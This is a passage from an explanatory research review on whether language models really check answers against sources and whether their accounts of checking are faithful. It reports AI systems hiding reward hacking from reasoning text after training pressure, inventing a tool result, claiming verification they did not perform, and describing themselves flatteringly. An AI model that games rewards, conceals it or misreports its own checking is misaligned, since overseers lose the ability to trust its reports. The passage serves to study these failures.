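A model can also produce a signal that an answer is probably wrong without comparing the answer with a source. The invented remark about Pell's family might produce such a signal because it doesn't sound like something an engineer would say. That signal would be useful, but it could be just as strong if the passage did contain the remark. The maths studies can't distinguish this kind of signal from one based on comparison, because the models had no source document.

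None of these studies recorded activations while a model followed an instruction to draft answers and check them against a supplied document. One may exist, and the methods for it are available. Researchers could extend the edited-passage test by changing the word in the written draft as well, and record the activations each time:

| Word in the draft | Word in the passage | Signal from a comparison | Signal from doubt about "lorries" |
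|---|---|---|---|
| vehicles | vehicles | Match | Low doubt |
| lorries | vehicles | Mismatch | High doubt |
| vehicles | lorries | Mismatch | Low doubt |
| lorries | lorries | Match | High doubt |

If a probe predicted a match in the first and last rows and a mismatch in the other two, the model's internal state would contain information about the relationship between the texts. The researchers would need to repeat the test with many other words to check that the probe had not just learned this example. They could then reverse the signal inside the model and see whether the model accepted a draft it would otherwise have rejected.

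To study silent drafts, researchers would first have to find patterns that represent different quotations before the model writes an opening quotation mark. They could then replace one of those patterns with the pattern for a quotation that isn't in the passage, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit" and "green", and see whether the model rejects it. They would also need the plain-request control, because if the patterns appear just as strongly without the instruction to draft and check, the instruction isn't producing them.

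## Tests of whether a model's account of its checking is true

Most users cannot inspect a model's activations, so they have to rely on what it writes. The model may write "Let me compare this with the passage" in its reasoning text, or "I verified each quotation" after it has answered. The line in the reasoning text could be part of a written check, so researchers can alter it and see whether the answer changes. The later statement can only describe a check, and that description may be false.

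### How often reflection changes an answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models do after they first reach an answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems. Another language model marked every line of reasoning that contained a possible final answer, and human reviewers judged 94% of the marks in a sample correct. The researchers called the text between one such answer and the next a "reflection" and recorded whether the answer changed.

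Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer or another correct one. For most models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where checking would presumably help more.

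A check should leave a right answer alone, so models that are usually right the first time will mostly confirm their answers even if every check is real. It is more informative to look at how many wrong answers get corrected. In one experiment, software stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning as soon as it detected a first candidate answer. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19 of every 100 first answers were therefore wrong, and further reasoning corrected a net 4 of them, or about one in five. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the further reasoning was not just for show.

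Reflections also seem to help during training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions that stopped at the first candidate answer, and others on solutions that continued to the sixth, with the same total amount of text. The longer solutions raised accuracy by an average of 4.05 points, 3.75 from better first answers and 0.3 from later corrections. Comparisons in Quote-Tuning's training material also improved the first attempt. Adding more examples of successful corrections to Kang and colleagues' training data didn't make the models better at correcting themselves.

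This method counts only what happens after the first complete answer, so it misses checks on earlier steps. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined checks of individual steps in which the model explicitly corrected itself, and found that the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer (20% compared with 5%). Written checks may be most useful before the answer is complete. A short quotation involves few earlier steps to check, apart from the choice of which sentence to quote.

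### Changing a step to see whether it matters

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested individual steps by altering them:

1. They cut the reasoning off after the step in question and added "The final result is", so that the model had to answer immediately.
2. They measured the probability of the model's original final answer, first with the step intact and then with small random changes to its numbers.
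3. They repeated the comparison after also changing the numbers in all the earlier steps.
4. They averaged the sizes of the two differences to get a "true-thinking score".

The third step is particularly useful for studying checks. If the earlier work is right, a check only confirms it, and altering the check may change nothing. If the earlier work contains errors, a correct check gives the model a chance to recover. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that altering a check lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.70 to 0.20 when they contain errors. The score, which averages the two drops, is (0.01 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.255. Judging by the first comparison alone, the check would have seemed to do almost nothing.

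Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less, which means that altering it moves the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one check, a model verified its simplification of a trigonometric expression. The researchers changed a 1 to a 4 and altered several exponents, which made the check nonsensical but had very little effect on the answer.

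In other cases, the model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer, because it followed errors that the researchers had planted in earlier steps. The researchers then strengthened a pattern of activations they had found by comparing high-scoring steps with low-scoring ones. At the most effective layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases. The written check evidently contained enough information to correct the answer, but the model had not used it.

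The score can miss some real effects. The model has to answer immediately, so it can't write "wait" and start again, even if a check would have led it to do so. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as approximate, and they developed it mainly for maths, where it is easy to change a number without disturbing the rest of the sentence.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion about 1,704 reasoning steps, taken from 314 responses, that it classes as "confabulated". The model's preferred answer never changed during these steps, and in about 90% of them that answer's probability moved by less than 0.001. The study argues that real verification would have led to at least some revisions. However, the preferred answer already had an average probability of 0.851, and researchers looking for empty steps are unlikely to pick ones that changed the answer. A more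 convincing test would be to plant an error at such a step and see whether the model continued as if nothing were wrong.

### What reasoning text leaves out

Even when a model reconsiders its answer, its reasoning text may leave out what changed the answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Inference-Time-Compute*, added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether the model's reasoning had acknowledged the cue's influence.

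Two of their cues closely resemble a self-checking prompt. In one, the researchers presented the model with an answer it would not normally give, as if it were the model's own, and asked it to think again. When the two early reasoning models they tested adopted the planted answer, the Qwen model acknowledged its influence 10% of the time and the Gemini model 1%. In the other, a user responded to the model's answer with "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" Models that changed their answers almost never gave the user's doubt as a reason. By contrast, the two reasoning models acknowledged another cue, a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, about half the time.

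These models are from around the start of 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. But the results are a reason not to trust a model's fluent explanation of why its second answer is better than its first, since it may have switched only because someone asked it to check.

Training can make such omissions more common. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning text as well. The model began to mention reward hacking less, but it was not necessarily doing it less.

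Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that during training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with the signs of them, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

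Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning text, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The affected run was small, wasn't part of any production model, and concerned shortcuts rather than checks. Still, a developer who rewarded a model for writing "I compared each quotation with the passage" could easily get more such sentences without the model making more comparisons.

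### Accurate reports and their causes

A model's report about itself can be accurate by luck. Suppose a model ends every answer with "I verified each quotation" because the prompt asked for verification, and it happens to write out a proper check each time. The statement is true, but the model would have written it even without the check. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a self-report faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if the process it describes also causes the report. They reserve "introspection" for reports that are both.

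Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an unfaithful report of how it did a simple sum. In the same study as the rhyming couplets, Lindsey and colleagues examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

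Claude's explanation is a correct way to do the sum and the one people usually give, but the right answer doesn't show that Claude used that method. A model could likewise describe a word-for-word comparison because that is how people usually explain checking.

Atkinson and colleagues created a test in which they knew what a true self-report would be. They invented 100 characters, such as a Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine, and gave each one random preferences over five attributes, including noise and price. They then trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for these characters. The training data contained only the choices, not the preferences. Because the preferences were random, the model couldn't guess them from common sense.

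To test the model, the researchers worked out from its choices how much weight it gave to each attribute. In a separate conversation, they asked it to rate the same weights from −100 to 100. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship:

| Stage of training | Choices match the intended preferences | Self-reports match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier (step 1,000) | 0.82 | about 0.25 |
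| Later (step 3,000) | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the model had largely learned what to choose but could not describe its preferences well. Further training on choices alone made its descriptions much more accurate. Smaller Qwen models did not show this pattern, and two of them eventually tended to describe preferences opposite to those their choices showed.

One explanation is that the preferences moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that put things into words could use them. When the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer, the later model's performance changed five or six layers sooner than the earlier model's. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter model in which only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers could change. Its self-reports were markedly better than when all 40 could change.

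### A test for a shared cause

Accurate reports could still have a different cause from the choices they describe. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, that each added one new character to the earlier or the later model. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapted models chose well for the new character but only the later one described its preferences accurately.

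Researchers gradually turned up each adapter's effect from zero and estimated how much each part contributed to the model's choices and, separately, to its self-reports. They then measured how similar the two sets of contributions were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful versions and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Reports depended most on layer 38 in both the faithful and unfaithful versions. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful versions, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

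These estimates only approximate cause and effect, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on just the parts of an adapter that mattered most for choices and tested the effect on reports, then did the reverse. The faithful versions needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's full effect. This is good evidence that the same learned information produced both the choices and the reports of them.

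The method works without anyone reading the self-reports, which could make it useful for claims that people can't verify. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so it can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded. A low score is especially hard to interpret. The task is also much simpler than real use, with five weights that add up in a straightforward way. The comparison of similarity scores covers only adapters for a single model.

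A report about checking also differs from a report about a preference because it describes an event in a particular conversation. To report a check truthfully, the model needs some trace of it in the text or in stored activations. A preference for quiet washing machines is a lasting tendency stored in the model's weights, so the model can draw on it in a new conversation. Atkinson and colleagues show that training can produce accurate reports about lasting preferences, but a claim such as "I compared three drafts before answering" would need a separate test.

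### Generic descriptions and suggestive wording

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour on nine evaluations, covering areas such as cheating on tasks and giving in to pressure from users. They compared 12 model versions' predictions with how often each behaviour occurred under different conditions. The correlations below are averages across models and evaluations:

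| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model describes itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model describes "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models describe themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

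The models were no better at describing themselves than at describing AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a 0% chance, for every subject, that it would abandon a correct answer if a user objected. The models also described themselves flatteringly, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

Records of past results were more useful than self-description for predicting a model's behaviour. When a model was given its own past results, its predictions correlated with its behaviour at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same results correlated at 0.28. A developer who wants to know how often a model checks quotations would probably learn more from logs of its work than from asking it. However, these tests concern what models say they would do. A model's report of a check it has just done may be more accurate,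 particularly if the check is still in the context.

Reports about a current task can be unreliable too. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 a task that was impossible because software rejected everything they submitted. With every tool call, each model had to rate from 1 to 7 how unpleasant its current state was. Each model could also use a tool that supposedly reset its "processing state" but had no effect on the task.

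After a model used the reset tool, its rating fell by an average of 1.17 points. A tool that only reported the system's status had a smaller effect, and none for Opus 4.5. The reset tool's description caused most of the fall, since ratings dropped just as much when the tool returned a neutral message. Telling the models to ignore such language and report only on progress did not suppress the effect in two of the four.

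The wording may have changed something inside the models, in which case the ratings could be accurate reports of an easily influenced state. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to the task, which stayed impossible throughout. A self-checking prompt is full of suggestive words such as "verify" and "exactly", which may lead the model to describe its answer as verified whether or not it compared anything.

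### How often models falsely claim to have checked

We have not yet found a published rate for how often models falsely claim to have verified quotations, though one may exist. The nearest figure is probably the 13% of tests in which Mythos 5 invented a tool result. The legal study's figure for phrases such as "directly supports" covers only wrongly accepted citations, so it isn't a general rate of false claims.

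The rate at which a model claims checks it didn't write out depends on the denominator. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with a written check and 40 without, and claims to have verified the quotations in 58 of the first group and 36 of the second. Of its 94 claims, 36 (38%) have no written check behind them. That percentage would fall if the model checked more often, even if it became no more honest. Comparing how often the model makes the claim with a check (58 of 60, or 97%) and without one (36 of 40, or 90%) is more informative. Because these two rates are close, the claim is very weak evidence of whether a check took place.

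If a model wrote no check, it might still have compared something silently, so a researcher could count its claim to have checked as unsupported but not always as false. More specific claims are easier to judge. For example, "I wrote out three drafts" is false if neither the answer nor the reasoning text contains them.

### Testing a reported check of a quotation

An experimenter can adapt the edited-passage test to reported checks, using the harbour passage and many other invented ones:

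1. Plant a quotation in the conversation as the model's earlier reply, and keep it the same throughout: "The pier can carry foot traffic this summer, but no vehicles until we replace the eastern piles."
2. Prepare several versions of the passage. One contains the quotation exactly, and the others make it false to different degrees.
3. In a new conversation for each version, ask the model whether it has verified that the quotation is exact.
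4. Count how often it says yes.

With invented results, the number of "verified" replies in 100 conversations might look like this:

| Version of the passage | Accurate comparison | Careless comparison | No comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the quotation exactly | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Has "lorries" instead of "vehicles" | 0 | 60 | 98 |
| Expresses Pell's remark in different words | 0 | 20 | 98 |
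| Leaves out Pell's remark | 0 | 5 | 98 |

Because the quotation stays the same, any change in the verdict must come from the passage. The different versions also help to separate poor checking from no checking. A careless model misses one changed word but notices a missing sentence, whereas a model that doesn't check approves the quotation in both cases. Half the passages should originally contain the less likely word, in case the model prefers "vehicles".

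If the model correctly judges whether the quotation matches the passage, it can compare the two texts when asked. But it may have compared them only because it was asked, and not before giving the quotation. The experimenter should therefore use another copy of the conversation to ask, "Did you compare this quotation with the passage before you gave it?" The experimenter, not the model, wrote the planted reply containing the quotation, so the model has no basis for a confident "yes", even if the quotation is exact. A better answer would be that the conversation contains no record of a check.

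An experimenter could test a model's reports about its own answers by using an open model and saving its reasoning text. After the model has written out a real check, the experimenter can delete the check from one copy of the conversation, leave it in another, and ask in each copy what the model did. If the two reports are equally detailed, the written check probably didn't produce them. With closed products, the experimenter can at least turn reasoning off where the product allows it and see whether the model's reports still describe writing drafts.

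Another control, based on Szeider's useless tool, could be to give the model a tool called "record_verification", with a description explaining that it only logs a request and doesn't compare any text. If using the tool makes the model more likely to call the "lorries" version verified, the model's report depends on the tool's name.

None of these tests would confirm a model's claim that it compared three drafts, because a single comparison is enough to get every verdict right. To test that claim, the experimenter could copy the conversation several times after the answer and ask each copy which two drafts the model rejected. The copies may give different answers, as with the secret words in Hangman, and at most one of those answers can be true.
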